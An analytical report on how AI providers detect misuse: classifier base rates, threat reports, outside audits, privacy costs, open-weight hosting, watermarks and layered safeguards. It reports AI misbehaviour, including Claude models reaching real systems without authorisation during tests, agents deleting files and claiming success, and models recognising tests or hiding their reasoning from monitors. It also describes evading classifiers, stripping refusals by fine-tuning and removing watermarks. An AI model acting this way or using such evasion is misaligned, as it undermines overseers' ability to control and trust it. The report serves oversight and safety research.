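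Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations, of which one in a million is malicious. Suppose also that it has a very good classifier, which detects 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

The classifier catches 990 of the 1,000 malicious conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the roughly one billion innocent ones, or about a million, so only about one in a thousand flagged conversations is malicious. If staff spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need about 83,000 hours, or around 42 years of full-time work for one person.

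A second check with the same accuracy changes this completely, provided its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first:

| Hypothetical stage | Malicious conversations left | Innocent conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | About a billion |
| After the classifier | 990 | About 1,000,000 |
| After an independent second check | 980 | About 1,000 |
| After a second check that repeats a fifth of the classifier's false alarms | 980 | About 200,000 |

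If the second check is independent of the first, about half the remaining conversations are malicious, and one person could review them all in roughly four weeks. But two checks are rarely independent. Both may wrongly flag a novelist's scene about a hacker, particularly if both are language models trained on similar text. The bottom row shows how quickly such shared errors worsen the result. The second check also misses ten more malicious conversations, and in practice it may miss many more, since an attacker who has learned to get past one check may get past the other.

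Looking at accounts instead of conversations also helps. If each account in the example has 50 conversations, there are 20 million accounts, and all the malicious conversations could come from 20 of them. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it would find practically all 20, along with about 380 innocent accounts. If it required at least five flags, it could expect to investigate almost no innocent accounts. This again assumes that false alarms fall at random, but the security teacher may set off the classifier every working day. A careful attacker can also stay below the threshold by spreading the work over hundreds of accounts.

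### Watching the model

A model can also misbehave when its user has done nothing wrong. An agent might delete a customer's files and report success, or break into a system that nobody asked it to touch. A classifier that detects malicious users is of little help in these cases, so the provider has to compare the agent's actions with its task.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews records afterwards from controls that can block an action before it happens. Reviewing afterwards allows a more careful check, but it may come too late to prevent harm such as the deletion of a database.

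Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such a search. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

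Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, though a Claude model reviewing other Claude models' work could share their blind spots. Most of the transcripts also came from tests and training, which are easier to search freely than customers' conversations.

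A monitor can catch more if the model writes out its reasoning before acting, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like. The company also has commercial reasons to publicise some of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the report accuses two of Anthropic's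 competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models.

In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude to run much of its hacking. The group's agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote any that was detected until the products no longer caught it. The group's planning and operations covered more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and it stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. Anthropic could see the process that kept producing new versions of the malware, whereas an antivirus company might have seen only the finished malware.

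The second case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They broke into companies and took the API keys that let those companies' software use AI models. They used one stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The company that owned the key was billed for this use, which appeared in the logs as its own. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the real customers. Vetting customers doesn't prevent this, because the provider has vetted the key's owner and not the person who stole it.

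OpenAI's cases from October show a different advantage of hosting a model, which is that the provider can see internal reports that operators write with it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using it to create the campaign's material.

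The operators of a Russian influence campaign that used ChatGPT had set up a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the employees themselves seem to have written much of what the centre published. Someone looking for AI-written propaganda would therefore have found little on the centre's website, but OpenAI had the operators' own descriptions of their work. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that these descriptions linked Russia to campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to it.

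OpenAI rated the campaign's reach as Category 5 on a six-step scale, the highest it had given any operation it disrupted. Some of the operators' claims drew official denials. The operators' reports to a superior are weaker evidence of success, since people who write such reports usually want to look effective.

The Iranian operators created seven fake journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk, but these comments appear to have attracted little attention.

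### Why the reports can't show what was missed

A threat report lists the misuse a provider found. Readers can't tell from it how good the monitoring is, because the provider doesn't know how much misuse there was in total.

Even the patterns in a report may reflect how the provider searched. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts had used AI to write malware. If Anthropic's classifiers recognise malware more easily than, say, a search for badly protected databases, malware writers will be over-represented among the accounts it bans, so the figure may not hold for attackers in general.

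A lack of detected misuse is just as ambiguous. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations using Claude Fable or Mythos, and credits the models' safeguards. The safeguards may well have stopped attackers, but fewer users or better-hidden misuse could also explain the finding.

Sometimes a provider doesn't notice that part of its monitoring is failing. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier.

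Providers could estimate how much misuse they miss by planting test conversations in the logs and counting how many their systems find. They could also compare two separate detection methods. Suppose classifiers find 100 malicious accounts, tips from outsiders lead to 80, and 40 are on both lists. The tips led to 40% of the accounts that the classifiers found. If they also led to 40% of all malicious accounts, there are 200 in total, and neither method found 60 of them. The true number would be higher if the same careful attackers evade both methods, but even a rough estimate would be more informative than another list of successes.

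### Where the provider can't look

Some customers buy access under a zero-retention contract, in which the provider agrees not to store their requests and the model's answers once the model has responded. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't later search months of conversations for patterns.

Confidential processing prevents the company that owns the server from reading the conversation. The server's hardware protects the memory the model is working in, and the user's phone checks which software the server is running before it sends anything. Messaging apps need something like this to add AI features while keeping their promise of private messages, and Meta makes a similar promise for its incognito mode. The company could include a classifier that blocks dangerous answers, but if the classifier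 sent conversations to staff, users would lose that privacy.

A developer may also see little when other companies sell its model. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google sell access to Claude and, depending on the contract, may hold the logs and know who the customer is. An app maker may send all its users' requests through a single account, so one malicious user's requests look like a small part of a busy account's traffic. Unauthorised resellers make this worse by passing many people's requests through stolen keys. One reseller that Anthropic investigated secretly sent customers' requests to another model instead of Claude and stole their login details.

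When an operation uses several models, each provider sees only part of the evidence. The Russian operators behind Stop News used other companies' tools to make videos, and OpenAI could not confirm which ones. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user whose updates suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with an operation against a prime minister without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved hundreds of staff and models running on local machines. OpenAI could not observe those models and learned about them only because someone involved also used ChatGPT.

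### Checks by outsiders

Since a provider can't be relied on to report its own weaknesses, outside evaluators have begun to examine providers' monitoring from within. METR is the most prominent, but its access has varied widely.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's evidence that its models would not cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. They suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples behind this suspicion were in the internal risk report but not the public one, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

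The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, although it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. METR got much more non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the removed information.

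One employee each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) says they found several new gaps, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though METR has not verified the fixes.

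This exercise concerned agents that OpenAI's own staff use, and the detailed description of monitoring in Anthropic's risk report is likewise about internal use. Weaknesses in internal monitoring don't prove that either company monitors customers badly. But monitoring customers is unlikely to be easier, because companies can log their own agents as thoroughly as they like, without the privacy limits that apply to customers.

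In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

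Gyges is right about authority, and a company facing a seriously damaging finding would have a strong reason to use its power. But an evaluator without authority can still be useful. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing records for METR.

AI companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that somebody else could clearly confirm or disprove, as Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. This would be a problem even for a regulator with full authority. For example, "We monitor for misuse" is almost impossible to audit, while a claim to detect 95% of planted test conversations in a named category within a day would be much easier to check.

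### The privacy cost

Better monitoring usually means a company looks at more of what people write. Users ask assistants about illnesses, debts, affairs and trouble with the police, often in more detail than they would type into a search engine. In the hypothetical above, staff would still read about 1,000 innocent conversations after a very good second check, and as many as 200,000 after a mediocre one. Some people will avoid asking about abuse or addiction if they think a stranger may read what they write.

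Logs kept for safety can also serve other purposes. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. That requirement ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Tools that group conversations, such as Clio, protect individuals far better than having staff read logs, but they don't limit what the company learns about its users as a group. Without identifying anyone, a provider with a billion users could notice an outbreak of illness before doctors report it, see that employees of a certain firm are suddenly asking about redundancy pay, or find out which arguments are winning over voters in a close election. The company could publish such findings, sell them, trade on them or give them to a government,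 and outsiders might never know.

Deleting logs sooner would reduce these dangers but make some misconduct impossible to find. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, which was possible only because it had kept the records of its own tests for seven months. Keeping customers' conversations that long would give investigators the same chance, but hackers, courts and governments could also try to obtain seven months of private conversations.

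Anthropic's threat report describes surveillance systems that people had built with Claude to identify and track dissidents. Anthropic could detect these systems because it can search what its users write. A government that gained control of a provider could use the same ability to find dissidents directly.

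## Where open weights go after release, and how much of their use can be observed

Anthropic and OpenAI caught hackers and propagandists by searching the logs of their own models. Meta has no such logs for most uses of Muse Spark Open, the large model whose weights it published on October 15. Companies that host the model can see some of that use, because it is too big for most people to run themselves.

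### From the download page to a private machine

On release day, Meta offered the weights on Hugging Face and in the cloud catalogues of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cloud customers can choose a model from these catalogues and run it on rented machines. Seven companies also sold access through an API: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, Together AI and OpenRouter. OpenRouter forwards each request to a host, and either company could record it.

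The copies soon start to differ. Meta supplied the weights at full precision and in a compressed version (Fernandez, 2026, *Muse Spark Open*). Other people can compress the model further with free software and upload the result under any name. They can also fine-tune it, and a team at Meta announced free software for this on release day in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

Fine-tuning all 816 billion weights with a common method takes about 13 terabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per weight. Many people instead train a small add-on, which leaves the original weights unchanged and makes a much smaller file to share. Others merge several models by averaging their weights. After a few such steps, a derivative model can have three or four ancestors and a name that mentions none of them. Tse and colleagues add that the original model's restrictions on use don't reliably carry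 over when people upload derivatives.

Anyone can copy these versions to a private machine, where no outside company sees what the model does. Their size is little obstacle. The compressed Muse Spark Open is about 493 gigabytes, which takes 11 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

### Who can run a frontier-size model at home

Running the model is much harder than downloading it. Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its weights are in separate groups (the experts), and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Fernandez, a token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each relevant layer, and 42 billion weights in total, about 5% of the model. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may use different experts and the machine has to keep all of them loaded.

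The weights need more than 1.6 terabytes at full precision, according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). At four bits per weight they would take 408 gigabytes, but the compressed format also stores scaling factors, and the actual size is 493 gigabytes. Apple's largest Mac Studio, a desktop computer, has 512 gigabytes of memory, which leaves too little room for the intermediate results of the calculation.

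Apple therefore split the compressed model between linked machines. In conversations of about 8,000 tokens, two Mac Studios generated about 25 tokens per second and four generated more than 36. Apple sells these computers and chose the test, and longer conversations would probably be slower. A speed of 25 tokens per second is faster than most people read, but slow for an agent. A task that takes 43,000 tokens of output, roughly what ZURB reported per task for Z.ai's GLM, would take the two machines about half an hour.

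In early November, a Mac Studio with enough memory cost at least $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. A pair cost about $44,600.

| How to run Muse Spark Open | What it takes | Who could read the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting provider | $1.25 per million tokens sent, $4.25 per million received | The host, and the routing service if there is one |
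| On rented servers, compressed | At least 700 GB of chip memory; Hugging Face used eight Nvidia B200 chips | The customer; the cloud company normally sees the account and the bill but not the text |
| On rented servers, full precision | At least 2 TB of chip memory; Hugging Face used 32 Nvidia H200 chips | The same |
| On two Mac Studios, compressed | About $44,600 | Only the owner |

Few people would buy the Macs to save money. Running nonstop for a year at 25 tokens per second, the pair would generate about 790 million tokens, which a host would sell for about $3,350. An agent also reads a lot of text, but even with ten input tokens at full price for each output token, the pair would have to run nonstop for more than three years to process tokens worth its purchase price, not counting electricity.

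Hosts can sell tokens this cheaply because they serve many customers at once. To generate a token, a chip must read the active weights from memory, and Apple notes that this limits the speed of generation. A host can read a set of weights once to generate the next token for dozens of customers, while a person at home reads it to generate one token. Hosts' low prices and the expensive hardware needed at home both push users of the largest models towards hosts.

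Some smaller models can run on consumer hardware. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists a gaming graphics card and Macs among the hardware that can run Meta's 30-billion-weight model. People who choose such a model give up some ability. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model for a single server was ten points below the top score on an Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single chip was 23 points below.

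Size therefore keeps the strongest open-weight models off most home computers, but it does little to stop the people investigators worry about most. A spy agency or a successful ransomware gang can easily spend $44,600 on hardware. It could also rent eight chips instead, for perhaps $40 an hour if each costs $5.

### What hosting providers can see

A hosting provider normally receives each request in readable form and knows which account is paying and which model is running. It could therefore use the same kinds of classifiers and investigations as closed developers. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms and the companies that deploy the models "the main remaining levers" once a developer has published weights. Meta could ask for such checks, because its licence requires larger hosts to negotiate a separate agreement.

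However, many customers don't want their host to monitor them, and hosts compete for those customers. In 2025, Fireworks AI promised in its documentation not to store prompts or answers for open models unless the customer agreed. OpenRouter also left this logging off by default, and offered a 1% discount to customers who turned it on. Both companies could still count tokens, which lets OpenRouter publish rankings of models without keeping the conversations.

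A host that stores nothing can filter requests as they arrive but can't search them later, as with a closed model under a zero-retention contract. The host may also have less reason than a closed developer to look for misuse. If criminals misuse Claude, news reports name Anthropic, but a host that sells dozens of companies' models may escape attention.

Even capable attackers sometimes use hosting services. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware sent requests through Hugging Face's API to an open-weight Qwen model, which wrote commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer.

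The Qwen model had 32 billion weights, so a state-backed group could easily have run it on its own server. Using Hugging Face was presumably simpler, and traffic to a well-known AI company may have looked less suspicious. But using Hugging Face also gave the company a chance to detect the requests and block the accounts, which would have stopped the malware from getting new commands.

The next group may avoid detection by trying several hosts and choosing the one that checks least, paying with a stolen card, or renting machines and installing the model itself. If the hosts that carry 90% of the traffic monitored it well, they would probably catch many careless users but far less than 90% of serious misuse, because people who wanted to hide their activity would move to the remaining hosts.

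Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how use of open-weight models divides between hosts and private machines. OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic it forwards. Mozilla found that 79% of surveyed developers use open models, but that figure doesn't separate those who call an API from those who run their own copy. The hosted share is probably high for models the size of Muse Spark Open and much lower for ones like Glimmer.

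The developers' complaints in Mozilla's survey fit this guess. Besides the cost and difficulty of deployment, 24% named maintenance and updates as a challenge with open models, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. A host takes over most of that work. But 26% named security, privacy or compliance, which could lead a hospital to run the model on its own machines.

Control over hosted traffic may also become more concentrated. Stripe, which processes payments for many online businesses, agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. A company that handles both payments and requests could link a suspicious customer to other accounts more easily than a small host could, but it would also learn more about its other customers.

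### Counting downloads and tracing derivatives

A developer without access to conversations can start with download counts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. By default, the site records a download when software requests certain small files, such as a model's configuration. The count can therefore include hundreds of downloads a month from one company whose test system fetches the model every hour, and it misses copies passed on by hard drive.

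The counts are still useful for deciding what to examine. If a derivative with its refusals removed suddenly becomes popular, testers know to evaluate that version. They can't tell from the counts whether people are using it to write fiction, study safety or plan a crime.

Researchers can also trace which models were derived from which. Uploaders often name the model they started from, but they can leave this out or lie. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so software can compare two models' weights and estimate whether one was derived from the other. Casper and colleagues say comparing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole platform would take millions of comparisons.

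The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of models. A set of 3,000 models has about 4.5 million pairs, and Hugging Face hosts far more than 3,000 models. If a test wrongly connected one unrelated pair in 10,000, those comparisons would add about 450 false relationships to the tree.

Merged models are harder to trace because most existing methods assume a single parent. Distilled models are harder still, since their weights can be completely different from the original model's. People can also deliberately alter a model to hide its origin. A family tree of models is probably most useful when a flaw turns up in a popular base model and researchers need a list of derivatives that may share it, but it covers only published derivatives.

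Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks its rules, but Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to identify these models reliably. Testing every upload takes a lot of computing power, particularly if testers also fine-tune each model to see what it can be made to do.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark could show investigators that a model wrote a particular text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the software slightly favours one half. In a 200-token text, a person who doesn't know the key uses about 100 tokens from the favoured half. If the text has 130, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because it would produce at least 130 in fewer than one in 50,000 texts of that length.

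A closed developer can apply the watermark on its servers. Someone who runs downloaded weights controls the software that picks the tokens and can switch the watermark off. For open weights, a developer would have to train the model itself to produce the watermark.

Casper and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary changes to a model, including compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (deleting less important weights), made such watermarks undetectable. If fine-tuning reduced the share of tokens from the watermark's favoured half of the vocabulary from 65% to 53%, investigators would need about 5,000 tokens instead of 200 for the same confidence. A fake news site with hundreds of articles might contain enough text, but a phishing email won't.

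A fingerprint identifies the model rather than the text it writes. The developer can train the model to give a strange answer to a secret question, then ask that question of an online service it suspects of running the model. Meta can use this to help find a large host that has avoided its licence. The developer cannot question a model on a stranger's private computer, and even when it identifies its model on a service, it does not learn what the service's users ask for.

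Casper and colleagues reviewed developers' documentation in October 2025 and found little about the use of either technique. None of the reports for ten widely downloaded model families, or for several image and video generators, mentioned a way to trace the model's origin. Some companies may use fingerprints without announcing them, since publicity could help people remove them. Watermarks meant for investigators are less useful if kept secret, because outsiders need a way to check for them.

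### Evidence from attacks and from other models

Attackers sometimes leave direct evidence of the model they used. Analysts identified the Qwen model used by the LAMEHUG malware because the malware had to contain instructions for reaching it. In August 2025, the security company ESET found a program that used OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to write ransomware scripts. ESET named the program PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware, but researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype.

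Both programs called a model while they ran. If a criminal instead uses a model beforehand to write ordinary malware, the finished file may contain no sign of which model helped, or whether any did. The same is true of a fluent phishing email. Counts based on such evidence will therefore miss most AI-assisted attacks and overrepresent the unusual ones whose malware contains prompts.

Tse and colleagues also suggest studying abuse of comparable closed models. If Anthropic sees criminals using Claude to negotiate with ransomware victims, developers of open-weight models can expect some people to try the same with theirs. Meta can make an especially close comparison, because PyTorch says that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with the closed Muse Spark 1.3. Meta can look for misuse of the closed version and test whether the open version also helps with it.

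This method is better for identifying types of misuse than for estimating how often they occur. People who expect monitoring may choose open weights to avoid it, so conversations on a closed model can leave out the most careful attackers. Occasionally a closed-model user reveals open-weight use, as when a ChatGPT user's updates showed OpenAI that an influence operation was using local models.

Shared incident reports could help most with hosted copies. Suppose Together AI finds an account using Muse Spark Open to attack hospitals. It could send the other hosts the account's network addresses and typical prompts, and each could look for the same group on its own service. Hosts that keep no conversations could only watch for new requests. A group running its own copy would not appear in the reports unless a victim reported the attack.

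Reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm. The owner of a stolen database will usually investigate eventually, but a person who reads AI-written propaganda has no reason to report it. Tse and colleagues accept that these methods leave a gap in what developers can see, and describe them as ways to discover classes of misuse. That seems right, because a developer could learn from them that people use its model for fraud but would have little basis for claiming that fraud is rare.

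### What outsiders can examine for themselves

Publishing a model's weights makes it much easier to study, although its users become harder to observe. Unlike an API customer, a researcher with the weights can record the numbers each layer computes, find patterns that accompany a certain behaviour, and change those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes too.

Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model might therefore refuse a dangerous request only because it has recognised a test. With the weights, a researcher can look for an internal pattern that appears when the model recognises tests, suppress it, and repeat the request. If the model then complied, that would suggest the original test had overstated its safety. The researcher would also need to check whether suppressing the pattern had disturbed the model's other abilities.

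Downloaded weights also stay the same. A company can replace a hosted model between two experiments, so a researcher who gets a different result may not know whether the model or the method changed. With downloaded weights, two laboratories can confirm that they are testing the same model by comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents. They still need to match the software settings and the level of compression, but they can repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has abandoned the model or gone out of business.

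Outsiders can also test a developer's claims without its permission. PyTorch calls Meta's Muse Spark Open "a top open source choice for safety", a claim made by Meta employees. Anyone with enough hardware can test the model's refusals and check whether they persist after fine-tuning, without waiting for the full evaluation report that Meta promised. By contrast, METR's review of Anthropic's risk report depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

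Some findings about Muse Spark Open may also apply to the closed model, Muse Spark 1.3, because the two share a base. A dangerous ability that comes from the base is likely to exist in both. Their refusals are less likely to match, since Meta gave the open version additional safety training.

Casper and colleagues warn that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that some use legal terms or technical obstacles to discourage tests of their safeguards. Researchers who can download the files may therefore still worry about publishing what they find. Without the training data, they also can't easily trace an unwanted behavior to its source. Even a careful study of Meta's original model may reveal little about a derivative that somebody fine-tuned later.

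The cost of hardware limits researchers as well as users. A university group might be able to run the compressed Muse Spark Open on eight rented chips, but retraining all of its weights would need many times more memory. Researchers will therefore probably do much of their detailed work on smaller models such as Glimmer, and will have to check whether their findings hold for larger ones. Because the weights are published, hosts could help by giving researchers access to a model's internal numbers as well as its answers, without asking Meta to open its own systems.

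## How safeguards against misuse hold up on hosted and downloaded models

People who download a model can test its refusals and keep training it until it stops refusing. A company that hosts its model doesn't give users the weights and can add several more protections, so no single one has to work every time.

### The layers, and what remains after a download

Security engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a threat gets through only where the holes line up.

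| Layer | What it does | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Remains, but users can supply the knowledge again |
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline harmful requests | Remain until someone retrains the model |
| Filters on requests and answers | Block or redirect dangerous conversations | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
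| Account checks | Connect use to a customer, who can lose access | Only at hosting providers that choose to check |
| Usage limits | Cap how many attempts a customer can make | Only at hosting providers that set them |
| Trusted access | Loosens the rules for vetted users | Gone, because everyone can get the same file |

Suppose refusals stop 90% of harmful requests, filters stop 90% of those that get past the refusals, and account checks stop 90% of the rest. On the hosted model, one harmful request in 1,000 succeeds. A downloaded copy keeps only the refusals, so one in ten succeeds, and nearly all do once someone removes the refusals. These invented figures overstate the hosted model's protection because real layers often fail on the same requests.

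When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it said that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training is built into the released weights, though the screening and monitoring can still protect Z.ai's own service.

Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can trivially switch off its filters, but Casper and colleagues still think filters can be very valuable to publish with it. A school that runs its own copy, for example, will probably want them. Filters help prevent accidents and careless use, but they don't stop the person who installed the model from misusing it.

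### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which shows how much a company can vary the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. The company introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a Fable user's request about hacking, biology or chemistry looks dangerous, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of refusing. This gives attackers less capable help while still answering harmless questions that look dangerous.

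Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's figure that these switches happened in under 5% of sessions, which could still mean almost 50,000 interruptions per million sessions. Since real attackers are rare, nearly all of the affected users were probably harmless. Anthropic also said its testing had found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets a model to answer most forbidden requests, but narrower tricks could still work.

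At launch, Anthropic expected harmless requests to cause fewer switches over time, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. On August 7 the company updated the biology safeguards, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new safeguards also miss dangerous requests more often. The drop could come from a more accurate classifier or from a more lenient one that misses more, and outsiders would need the miss rate to tell which.

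Even an excellent classifier can't distinguish a security team's tests of its own company's network from an attack if the two look exactly alike. Trusted access is meant for such teams. The provider checks who the applicants are and what they do, then marks their account so that its servers apply looser rules to their requests. The provider can remove the mark if the team abuses the access.

Safeguards can differ by subject as well as by customer. In June, Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, a version without the cyber restrictions. According to i-SCOOP, Anthropic also planned to give biology researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place.

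Anthropic also decided to keep all traffic to these models for 30 days, which lets investigators review what a trusted customer did. The policy appears to rule out zero-retention contracts.

Vetting has other drawbacks. The provider decides who deserves trust, and a large bank can prove its identity more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software. Anyone who steals a vetted customer's API key also gets the looser rules.

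Z.ai's vetting of GLM-5.3's first users was temporary, since the company planned to delay releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

### Why OpenAI tested an altered version of gpt-oss

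A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses them, so it has to consider the most harm a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that a determined attacker will alter the model first. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. An altered version beat the experts' score of about 20%.

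OpenAI altered gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. In one version, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% while the model kept its general ability. The researchers then trained other versions to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who still couldn't train such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not publish the altered weights.

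Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague or unstated, which makes their tests hard to interpret. A model that adds nothing to what a state laboratory can do might still greatly help a lone amateur.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on biology and hacking. They also compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but only on biology.

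| Test | Altered gpt-oss against closed o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that textbooks leave out | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Fixing problems in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
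| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Breaking into simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

The extra hacking training barely helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so the researchers gained nothing by removing refusals. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security. If weaknesses like these were holding back its hacking, better general-purpose agents will also be better hackers, even without hacking training.

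Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A hosting provider could notice or limit so many attempts. On a private machine, they take only time and electricity, although the owner of a live network might detect an attack on it.

### How the results supported release

OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss rested on both the model's absolute ability and its marginal risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most tests. On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

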